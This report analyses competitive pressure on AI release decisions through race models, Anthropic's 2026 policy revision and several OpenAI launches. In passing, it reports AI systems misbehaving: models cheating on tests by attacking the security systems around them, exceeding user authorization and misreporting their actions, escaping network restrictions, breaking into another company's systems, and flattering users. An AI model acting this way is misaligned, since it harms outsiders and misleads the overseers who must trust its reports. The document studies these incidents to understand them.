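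Pressure can also strengthen an incentive to race. If it adds only 0.5 to the felt value of releasing in the coordination game, managers need to be 83 percent sure that their rival will hold before they hold too, up from 67 percent. Managers who were 75 percent sure would hold when calm and release under pressure. They would need both a conditional rule and some protection against their own impatience.

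A company may expect its rival to release but not know whether it faces the prisoner's dilemma or the temptation game. A rule of its own would reduce its profit by 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and increase it by 1 in the temptation game. The rule would therefore raise its expected profit only if the chance of a prisoner's dilemma is below one in three.

None of these payoffs includes harm to outsiders, which a clear-headed company may ignore. Suppose the payoffs are 6, 8, 5 and 7, in the same order as in the table, and each release does outsiders 4 units of harm. Both companies prefer releasing together to holding together, so they have no reason to agree on a rule, and even calm managers would release. After subtracting the harm to outsiders, the total payoff is 6 if both release and 12 if both hold. If the law made each company pay for the harm it caused, its payoffs would become 6, 4, 5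 and 3, and it would do better by holding whatever the other company did.

### Models of AI races

Economists who model AI races usually assume that everyone is clear-headed. In an early example, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed that the advantage of finishing first can lead developers to sacrifice safety. Each developer in their model makes a single decision. Later models let developers watch one another and respond.

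In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from a complete pause to a full race. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, rises at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any time while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, but not otherwise. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's increases.

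Each firm can race, or it can "pace" by keeping level with the threshold. A firm that races gains extra capability at a rate of 1 − *g*. If both race, each benefits from its own progress but suffers from its rival's, so racing together earns more than pacing together when the disaster rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the rival will race regardless, its progress does the same damage whether the firm races or paces, so racing is the best reply up to a higher disaster rate, (1 − *g*)α.

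With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, these limits are 0.5 and 1. When the disaster rate is below 0.5, the firms race and both earn more by doing so, like the companies that preferred to release together. When it is above 1, a firm gains by slowing down even against a rival that always races. Between the limits, either racing or pacing can be self-sustaining, as in the coordination game. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm slightly ahead would lose about 1.5 percent by slowing down for a rival that never slows. The same slowdown is worthwhile if the rival will pace once it has caught up, so racing and slowing down can be equally rational, depending on what the firm expects of its rival.

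Secrecy can turn this into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the disaster rate is 0.9, firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, and each can hide its progress for one unit of time. Relative to its initial profits, a firm then gets 0.40 if both pace, 0.41 if it races secretly while its rival paces, 0.26 if it paces while its rival races secretly, and 0.34 if both race. If progress were visible immediately, a firm that broke away would get only 0.34 because its rival would race at once. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the time that progress stays hidden. A conditional release rule also depends on detection, since a company can't respond to a breach it doesn't see.

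In these models, a firm that slows down reduces the danger it faces. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that slowing down doesn't reduce the danger and reaches a bleaker conclusion. If a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, a firm bears the same expected loss from a catastrophe whether it waits or not, so its choice depends only on the prize for being first, however large the loss. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a large enough risk turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Players in that model choose before a race begins, while Tan's are already racing.

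The disagreement depends on how much one company's restraint reduces the total risk. Tan's assumption is reasonable if several rivals are close behind and will deploy regardless, but less reasonable if the leader is well ahead or others would use the extra time to improve safety.

Gan (2026) illustrates this with numbers in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable during a dangerous period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. Each lab counts only its own third of the industry's expected loss, but keeps the whole benefit of improving its chance of winning a commercial prize.

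If all three labs race, they spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. The common rule that is best for the labs themselves would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent. If one lab adopts that pace alone, its rivals slow only a little, reducing their research share from 50 to 35 percent. The risk then falls to 57 percent, a drop about 27 percent as large as the one under the common rule.

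By Gan's formulas, a lab that slows alone finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in eighty. If the value it keeps without the prize is 1, its expected payoff is about 0.48 when all three labs race, 0.38 when it alone slows and 1.59 when all three slow. Slowing alone therefore lowers its expected payoff by about a fifth. But it also cuts the chance of catastrophe for everyone else by 18 percentage points, so a lab that cared enough about outsiders might still choose it.

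Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the pull of the prize so that the labs in the model would race at the assumed speed. The figures are therefore not forecasts, and the model can't show that real labs are racing because of the prize. With a starting risk of 25 percent, a common rule still reduces the risk to about 4 percent, but the prize accounts for less of the difference.

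Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, each lab therefore gains as much from racing as before. Even if every lab spent 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the risk from racing would fall only to 54 percent, partly because the labs would speed up.

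A conditional rule needs less cooperation than a law that binds everyone. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled developers who could promise one another to take precautions. A promise took effect only if both sides agreed, and anyone who then broke it faced a penalty. When skipping precautions made development 1.5 times as fast and the chance of disaster was between about 33 and 78 percent, safe work was better for the group but individuals tended not to choose it. In that range, voluntary promises with penalties produced more safe behaviour than penalties alone. They also left developers free to move fast when the risk was low. But a disaster in this model hurts only the developer who took the risk, so the model is weak evidence about rules meant to protect outsiders.

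### Scientists racing to publish

Research on scientists racing to publish first provides evidence that competition can lower the quality of work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines researchers who determine the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The researchers deposit their results in a public database, which records objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data.

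Hill and Stein predicted each structure's citations using facts that researchers could know before they started. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points, or about 60 percent, more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Researchers finished the structures with high predicted citations more than two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

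Work on important proteins might be worse simply because those proteins are harder to study. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at federally funded groups whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures, and who care less about publishing first. These groups' work suffered less on important proteins than other groups' work did, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation. In a survey experiment Hill and Stein ran with scientists in several fields, those led to expect strong competition planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

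This looks more like a response to incentives than a loss of self-control. The projects lasted for months, and the scientists in the survey could say calmly that competition would make them do fewer checks. But the comparison between groups can't rule out excitement, since people who care less about being first may also get less excited about a rival.

Teams may overestimate how much they lose by coming second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what teams lose when a rival publishes first. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), a research magazine from Northwestern University, second-place projects were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal and got 21 percent fewer citations. Scientists had expected 59 percent fewer citations, according to a passage from the magazine quoted by iSchools. If they choose their pace based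 on that belief, they are responding sensibly to a mistaken estimate of the reward. Telling them the true figure might help with much less effort than a cooling-off period or a treaty with rivals, so neither of those would be the obvious remedy.

AI managers could similarly overestimate what they would lose by coming second, and they could use past launches to check their estimates. But haste may have different consequences in AI, because releasing a better model can't undo the release of a dangerous one. In protein structures, later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, at a cost that Hill and Stein estimate at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

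### Anthropic's 2026 revision

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that no longer implies the company will pause on its own if its protections fall behind. The new policy separates what the industry should do from what Anthropic plans to do alone. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. If it goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must discuss how its models and protections compare with those of competitors, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

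Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the revision, argues that a company shouldn't commit to pausing while others continue. He thinks some close competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that it might help them raise money and recruit staff. He also expects a long "grey zone" in which a developer can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. He thinks a company that paused during this period would look alarmist and might be less able to persuade governments later.

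He denies that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. A rival in a prisoner's dilemma would also take advantage of a pause, so his objection makes most sense if he suspects that some rivals would refuse joint restraint even if they could trust everyone to comply. In that case, a conditional promise between companies would achieve little, and governments would have to impose the rule.

Karnofsky's other main complaint is that the old policy set a requirement Anthropic couldn't realistically meet. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next capability levels within two years, and people generally understood the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers once they did. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff could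 either put effort into projects that would probably fail, or make small improvements and hope the requirement didn't apply soon.

Karnofsky thinks an ambitious but achievable rule works much better. The earlier policy also called for strong defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) in areas such as chemical and biological weapons. Building them required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have reached its current level of protection without something like the policy.

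Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. One said Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses, and that he should hold the company to it. Another accepted that people had expected Anthropic to adjust the policy as it learned more, but said they had not expected it to remove the if-then commitment itself, and that people had relied on the promise, even in choosing their careers. Critics also argued that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when its competitors did, it could have written that into the policy.

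Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a firm commitment. But he points out that the policy had always allowed for revision and had specifically mentioned that other developers might not make similar commitments. His own 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment had suggested an escape clause for when a developer outside the arrangement was close to building more capable models. He guesses that the claim that people relied on a promise is at least partly true, but is surprised by how few specific examples he has seen.

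The escape clause is a good answer to the charge that he personally changed his position, but a weaker one to people who heard a firmer commitment from employees. A company can't fairly benefit from being trusted to pause and then rely on a clause its own staff didn't mention.

Some critics objected less to the broken promise than to what Anthropic did next. They argued that if competition was forcing it to abandon a useful protection, it should have said so loudly and campaigned for governments to restrain every company. They also objected that Karnofsky treated the lack of political support as fixed, although AI companies help shape it. A defender replied that the new risk reports and industry-wide recommendations were meant to encourage regulation. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that would lose too much by restraining itself alone has a particular reason to seek a rule that binds everyone.

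### Strained judgment or a badly designed rule

Karnofsky reports that there was pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities. This could be a sign of strained judgment, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. But the old policy could also explain the pressure, because concluding that a model had these capabilities would have forced a pause or slowdown.

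Even a company thinking calmly and clearly would have a reason to avoid such a finding. Suppose it would lose 100 by pausing and 200 by continuing with a dangerous model, and outsiders would lose another 2,000 if it continued with that model. If the company counts only its own losses, it will pause when it thinks the chance that the model is dangerous is above 50 percent. If it counted everyone's losses, it would pause at about 4.5 percent. When its estimate falls between those figures, the company has a motive to call the evidence inconclusive.

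Karnofsky's account is therefore better evidence of a badly designed rule than of worse judgment, because the people with the most to lose from a finding were also responsible for making it. The contrast with jailbreaks also supports this reading, since the same company, under similar competition, worked hard to meet a requirement it could achieve.

The revision doesn't look like a launch-week impulse either, because Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before it took effect. He considered waiting to make the change until the old policy was about to force a pause, but thought other developers would then conclude that they could scrap commitments as soon as those commitments became inconvenient. A year of argument gives people time to catch errors caused by haste or excitement. It protects less against the slow change in standards that Diane Vaughan described at NASA, or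 against the influence of money. One critic pointed to the fortunes that people at Anthropic stood to make.

Outsiders also cannot take Karnofsky's word that the classifications were reasonable, because he helped design both the original idea and its replacement. His report is believable because it is unflattering to his own company, but it also supports the change he wanted. To find out whether pressure affected the classifications, someone independent would have to examine the test results behind them.

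Anthropic responded by removing the automatic pause, so staff can now report a danger without triggering one. This should make honest reporting easier, but it also removes the protection the pause was meant to provide. The company could instead have kept the automatic pause and let outside evaluators decide whether a model had crossed the danger threshold. Karnofsky favours outside review and hopes to make it regular soon, but worries about finding reviewers who are competent and free of conflicts of interest. The policy requires outside review only at a very high capability level. Outside evaluators would also not solve the other problem, because Anthropic would lose just as much by pausing alone, whoever made the finding.

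### Telling the two diagnoses apart

An early release looks much the same whether managers judged poorly or responded to a real incentive. The following observations would help distinguish these explanations.

| What to observe | If judgment has worsened | If managers are responding to a race |
|---|---|---|
| Calm outsiders decide with the same evidence and the company's payoffs | They hold | They release |
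| The company drops its launch date, but its rivals keep theirs | Managers become more cautious | They still want to release |
| All leading rivals accept an enforceable rule to wait | Managers resist joining | They join |
| Managers predict their choice months ahead | They don't expect to cut tests | They expect to cut tests if a rival moves |
| Managers privately estimate the danger as launch approaches | Estimates fall without new evidence | Estimates stay the same, but managers accept more risk |
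| Managers choose which tests to cut | They drop even quick, informative ones | They drop slow tests that tell them little |

The comparison with calm outsiders is the most useful because it keeps the incentives the same. A company could give experienced managers elsewhere a disguised version of a past decision and ask what they would do if they cared only about the company's profits. It could then ask what they would do if they also counted harm to the public. The difference between the two answers would show how much of the problem comes from ignoring that harm.

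Some of the other observations can be misleading. A company whose judgment is sound might still refuse a common rule if it expected to win the race, or if both sides earned more by racing. People who have adjusted to months of pressure may predict their own choices correctly and still choose badly. Private estimates are useful only if managers have no reason to distort them, so the company might collect them anonymously and reward accuracy.

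There is already some weak evidence on whether companies would join a common rule. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. These statements are what one would expect from people who want joint restraint but don't want to stop alone. But voicing support commits a company to little, and accepting inspections and penalties would be much better evidence.

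Anthropic's revision also makes it possible to test how the old rule affected its capability findings. Independent evaluators could compare findings from before and after February 2026 without knowing which period each came from. If Anthropic now reports dangerous capabilities on evidence that it would previously have called inconclusive, the threat of a pause was probably distorting its earlier findings. The comparison wouldn't show whether staff distorted them knowingly.

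## Whether AI release decisions show these conditions

Most of the evidence that would distinguish poor judgment from a response to competition is in companies' internal records. Outsiders have to rely on what companies publish and what employees tell reporters, but they can still look for five signs of pressure on a release: the company set the date before its tests ended, cut testing time, timed the release around a rival's launch, overruled recorded objections, or changed its criteria as a model came close to triggering them.

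### What the signs can show

A calm company that was only following its incentives could show any of these signs, so the details matter more than the sign itself.

Companies often have ordinary reasons to set a launch date early. They have to reserve computing power and brief customers, and they usually know roughly how long testing takes. An early date is more worrying if nobody has decided what to do when a test fails or runs late.

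Shorter testing may reflect better tools, since software can now run overnight some tests that once took a team weeks. A calm company would also test less if delay had become more expensive. The tests a company dropped are the best clue to whether pressure affected its judgment, because clear-headed managers would keep the informative ones for as long as they could.

Timing a release around a rival's launch is the weakest evidence about judgment. It shows an incentive to race, but it suggests poor judgment only if the company also skipped something it had good reason to do.

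Overruled objections are hard to interpret without knowing how common objections are. In a large company, somebody will object to almost every release, and managers who always gave in would release almost nothing. It helps to know whether managers asked the objectors to prove the model was dangerous or its supporters to prove it was safe.

A company may change its criteria because it learns, as a model approaches a threshold, that the threshold was badly drawn. Anthropic made this argument as part of its case for revising its policy in 2026. But even calm managers have a motive to loosen a rule once a model comes near it, so one can infer little about their state of mind from the fact that they loosened it.

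The table applies the five signs to four releases by OpenAI. A dash means that the accounts discussed below don't mention the sign.

| Release | Date set before tests ended | Testing time cut | Timed by a rival | Objections overruled | Criteria changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Yes | Yes, to one week | – | Staff complained | – |
| o3, April 2025 | Target date reported | Yes, to days for some testers | General competition | – | New framework at launch |
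| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | – | – | – | Yes | Tightened afterwards |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | – | – | Reported, but OpenAI denied it | Reported request for more time | – |

### GPT-4o's week of tests

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that members of the safety team had felt pressed to speed through the new tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Testers then fitted the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from staff.

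A member of OpenAI's preparedness team said anonymously that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company had not cut corners and would allocate more time in future.

The week covered only part of the testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, worked on versions of the model from early March to late June, starting about two months before the launch and finishing after it. Some of the later testing may have concerned multimedia features that OpenAI had held back for further safety work.

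The team member also said that he and the company's leaders had agreed in April on a fallback plan. If the evaluations found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A calm company would make this kind of plan, because it could then keep its launch date without having to release the newest version. But the plan could help only if one week was long enough to find something alarming and someone had time to recognize it. OpenAI had warned its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the leaders, that the group would have limited time to analyse them.

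OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) states that a model's risk after safeguards must be rated "medium" or lower. The rule set no minimum for the testing behind that rating, so a company could comply with it after a week of testing or after six months. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass and complained about the process. The case is good evidence that a launch date can shorten safety work at an AI company, but it does little to show that anyone judged the results badly.

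### Shorter tests in 2025

Held's promise of more testing time doesn't seem to have lasted a year. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces an April 2025 Financial Times report citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, who said that staff and outside groups now had days to test new models, down from several months. Some testers had less than a week with the reasoning model o3, which OpenAI hoped to release as early as the week after the report. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months.

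OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

Automation can speed up testing with a fixed set of questions, but it helps less with finding out what a model can do when someone works hard to get the most out of it. METR, which tested o3 for OpenAI, said on the record that it did so in a relatively short time and with only simple software for letting the model act on its own. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. This is better evidence than an anonymous complaint because METR named a specific way its results might understate the model's abilities.

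The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had only partly kept a commitment to build and test specially trained versions of its models, for example to see whether they could help make a virus more transmissible. It had done this with an older, less capable model but not with its most advanced ones. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the safety report for o3-mini included such a result only for GPT-4o, on a single biological task. These tests require outside experts, special data and computing power, so a company under competitive pressure has an obvious motive to skip them. But they are also among the more informative tests because they show what a determined misuser might achieve, so a company that took harm to outsiders into account would have been reluctant to give them up.

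OpenAI said there was no agreed recipe for such training and that its own methods were the best it could manage. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, thought the public deserved to know if the company was not keeping its commitment.

OpenAI's criteria changed at about the same time. OpenAI noted in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that this was the first launch under Version 2 of its framework, and that neither model reached the High threshold in any of its three tracked categories. That doesn't show how the models would have scored under the earlier version, so the timing alone isn't evidence that OpenAI changed a threshold so that they would pass. When the publication Obsolete asked about the shorter tests, a spokesperson pointed to the updated framework. Staff need to know the rules to object when one is broken, and a former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures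 had been so compartmentalized that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

### The sycophancy update

Later that April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision to release it.

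The update had done well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style. None had specifically flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers.

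As OpenAI framed the choice, release was the default and the testers had to justify stopping it, much as Morton Thiokol's engineers had to justify stopping the *Challenger* launch. But OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline or a rival in its account, and Thiokol's engineers had warned of the fault that destroyed the shuttle.

The decision also looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of the faulty updates and 30 percent of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has about a 23 percent chance of being faulty. That is high enough to justify a few more days of testing, especially for a product so many people use, but a calm manager could have decided otherwise because the company could withdraw the update. OpenAI could find the true figures by counting how often its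 testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well.

Before the failure, the safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence was only qualitative and user metrics looked good. This shifts the burden of proof, but someone still has to decide during launch week how much concern is enough to block a release.

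### The "code red" and GPT-5.2

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which outperformed OpenAI's best model on several measures. On December 1 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent staff a memo declaring a "code red". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delayed work on advertising and AI agents. Sun (2025) relayed a report in The Verge that OpenAI had moved up the release of its next model, GPT-5.2, from later in December to December 9. The model came out on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

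Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products and other applications, said that the code red had helped with the release but was not why it came that week, and that OpenAI had worked on the model for many months (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Selected customers had been trying it for several weeks, which Kahn took to mean that OpenAI had finished it before the memo. But they could have been using an earlier version. The Financial Times had complained in April that OpenAI ran safety tests on near-final versions, though the company said these were "basically identical" to the released models.

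According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, some employees asked for a later release date so they could improve the model. The article doesn't suggest that they thought it was dangerous, and these reports don't describe a safety test that OpenAI skipped. If the tests were already complete, releasing the model a week or two earlier would not have made the release less safe.

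Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that, according to chief research officer Mark Chen, OpenAI had used the term several times to get staff to drop other work and concentrate on one goal, so the name does not necessarily indicate alarm. Google's management also declared a code red after ChatGPT appeared, as Goldman (2025) recalls in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* relays a Wall Street Journal report and describes Altman as apparently panicking that a weaker ChatGPT might not earn enough to pay for $1.4 trillion of deals, but a reporter's description is weak evidence of someone's mood. The deals would have given even a calm executive a strong incentive to respond to Google quickly.

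### What held releases back in 2026

Launch pressure does not always overcome caution, since companies sometimes delay or cancel models they have already built. In 2026 OpenAI did both, and Meta delayed a model. These decisions could have come from a rule fixed beforehand, managers' discretion at the time, or public alarm. The table separates these causes as far as public accounts allow.

| Decision | Rule fixed beforehand | Left to discretion | Alarm at the time |
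|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on Astra work, August | A published "Critical" level that calls for stronger safeguards | Which work to stop, and for how long | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Astra's restricted release, September | Safeguards required before release | Whether the safeguards were enough | The same break-in |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The 2025 promise to block launches over behaviour | How good the model had to be | Further incidents and calls to slow down |
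| Meta's delay of a Muse model | None identified | Apparently the whole decision | Debate about an industry slowdown |

OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model is at this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its conclusion about Astra the night before the announcement, after evaluations from the previous few days, and immediately paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until it had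 the right safeguards.

OpenAI first published that framework in December 2023, when no model was near this level. Setting the rule early seems to have helped in the way its supporters hope. Staff didn't have to define danger under the pressure of a launch, and OpenAI acted on the possibility of danger without waiting for proof.

But OpenAI's managers were also dealing with an emergency. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. The company linked the two-week pause to the break-in, which did not involve Astra. After classifying Astra as possibly Critical, it added monitoring for all use of the model with tools.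 It seems that the incident and managers' discretion led to the general pause, while the framework led to at least some of the controls specific to Astra. OpenAI also said it needed an approach extending beyond the framework, which means the rule written in advance had not covered everything that worried its managers.

In June 2025, as OpenAI's models approached the framework's High level for biology, the company announced stronger safeguards and more testing. This suggests that the framework could also prompt action without a public emergency, although announcing safeguards disrupts a company less than stopping work does.

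Alarm can correct a company's judgment, but it can also distort it. A company that has just caused a scandal may stop harmless work because stopping looks responsible. OpenAI reported great cost and delay to its research, and estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It is hard for an outsider to judge whether that was excessive, because the answer depends on how dangerous the work would have been without monitoring.

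OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and said its safeguards were good enough for release. The company had restarted its large training run four days earlier. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and accepted that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that no earlier model had received the Critical rating.

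The rule required safeguards, but OpenAI decided for itself whether they were sufficient, 25 days after it first announced that Astra might be Critical. Its evidence included a test in which models could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 percent of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in later simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks through software suppliers. The two tests set different tasks, so both results may be right, and a judgment about Astra's safety depends heavily on who chooses the tests.

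It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI's standard had loosened since 2024. Astra's Critical rating describes what the model can do without safeguards, while the old "medium" ceiling applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so Astra might have passed the old rule too. But OpenAI now asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which seems to give managers more discretion than a fixed ceiling on a score, although scoring also required judgment.

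OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra four weeks after clearing its predecessor, Astra, for release. The new model was due in October, but in internal tests it sometimes exceeded what users had authorized and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Free Press Journal) reports that she told the Wall Street Journal the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The news came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when the company had an obvious reason to want a new product to show.

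The decision fits the commitment OpenAI made after the sycophancy failure to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. None of these reports gives a numerical standard or the date OpenAI set it, so the "bar" could have been a fixed threshold or a judgment made that month. Jain described a trade-off between the model's improved persistence and staying within limits, which sounds more like weighing than applying a threshold. Public scrutiny was intense by then, and OpenAI could keep selling the existing Astra while it worked on a replacement, so a calm company thinking only of its reputation might well have made the same choice.

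An incident on September 20 offers a rough test of whether OpenAI followed a rule it had written in advance. Under a procedure OpenAI announced in August, staff alerted to a likely violation of a critical security boundary were expected to pause the activity unless they could conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The rule resembles the automatic halts on stock exchanges, which *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes as stops "written when everyone was calm", though OpenAI wrote its rule after a break-in. In the September incident, an agent in training got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. By Mint's account, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If the alert belonged to the most serious class, staff took much longer than the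 procedure allowed, but it may have belonged to a lower class, to which the 30-minute limit didn't apply.

Much less is known about Meta's decision. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said the company delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He said this while suggesting that the industry didn't need a common slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta's discretion as adequate. The delay shows that a large developer will sometimes wait, but outsiders can't tell why Meta did without some record of the tests and the standard the model had to meet.

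### The decisions nobody sees

These cases are a poor sample of release decisions because decisions made on schedule and without dissent are rarely described in public. Reporters hear about a release when someone inside the company is unhappy with it, and a company explains its decision at length when something has gone wrong in public. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of its launch, and only one led to an account of how the company had weighed its testers' doubts.

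If rushed release decisions become public more often than others, the public cases can badly mislead anyone estimating how common rushed decisions are. Suppose a company makes 40 release decisions, of which 10 are rushed. If 40 percent of the rushed decisions and 2 percent of the others become public, outsiders will see, on average, four rushed decisions and fewer than one of the others. About 87 percent of the decisions they see will be rushed, although only a quarter of all the decisions were.

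Decisions to hold back a model become public for different reasons. A company gains credit by announcing that it has delayed a dangerous model, especially while governments are considering regulation, but has less to gain from announcing that it considered a delay and decided against it. Managers may also quietly cancel weak models long before any launch date, without anyone counting this as caution. Nearly all the detailed cases also come from OpenAI, which may reflect the attention it attracts, its former employees' willingness to talk, or its own disclosures as much as any difference in how it makes decisions.

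Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a remedy that a single company could adopt. Before acting on each important decision, the company would record it, along with the person responsible and any challenge. It would then publish how many decisions were challenged, how many changed as a result, how many it stopped, and how long checking took. They consider the number changed after a challenge more informative than the number stopped. The figures would give a total to compare the leaked cases against, but only if staff logged their objections beforehand and the company couldn't leave out awkward decisions.

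Researchers could start without the companies' help by listing every major model released over several years and using system cards, outside testers' records and interviews to establish when testing began and ended. They could then check whether testing was shorter when a rival had launched in the previous month, and whether those models later had more safety problems, much as Cohen and colleagues did with drugs approved in December. Even a clear link wouldn't show whether excitement or incentives were the cause, but it would show how often competition shortens testing, including at companies whose employees never talk to reporters.

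## Whether an AI release resembles a rocket launch

NASA's decision to fly *Challenger* is the best-documented decision made under launch pressure. How much an AI company can learn from it depends on how closely a release resembles a launch, which differs between hosted models and published weights. A hosted model runs on servers the company controls, and customers reach it over the internet.

### Six points of comparison

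| | Shuttle launch | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment of decision | A final poll, then ignition | Several, as access widens | One upload |
| Reversibility | None after ignition | The company can end access | None |
| Closing window | Orbit, weather and schedule | Rivals and the company's own plans | The same |
| When failure shows | Usually during the flight | Days, months or never | Possibly years later, or never |
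| Who bears the harm | Mainly the crew | Users and outsiders | Users and outsiders |
| How often it recurs | Nine times in 1985 | Often several times a year | Varies by company |

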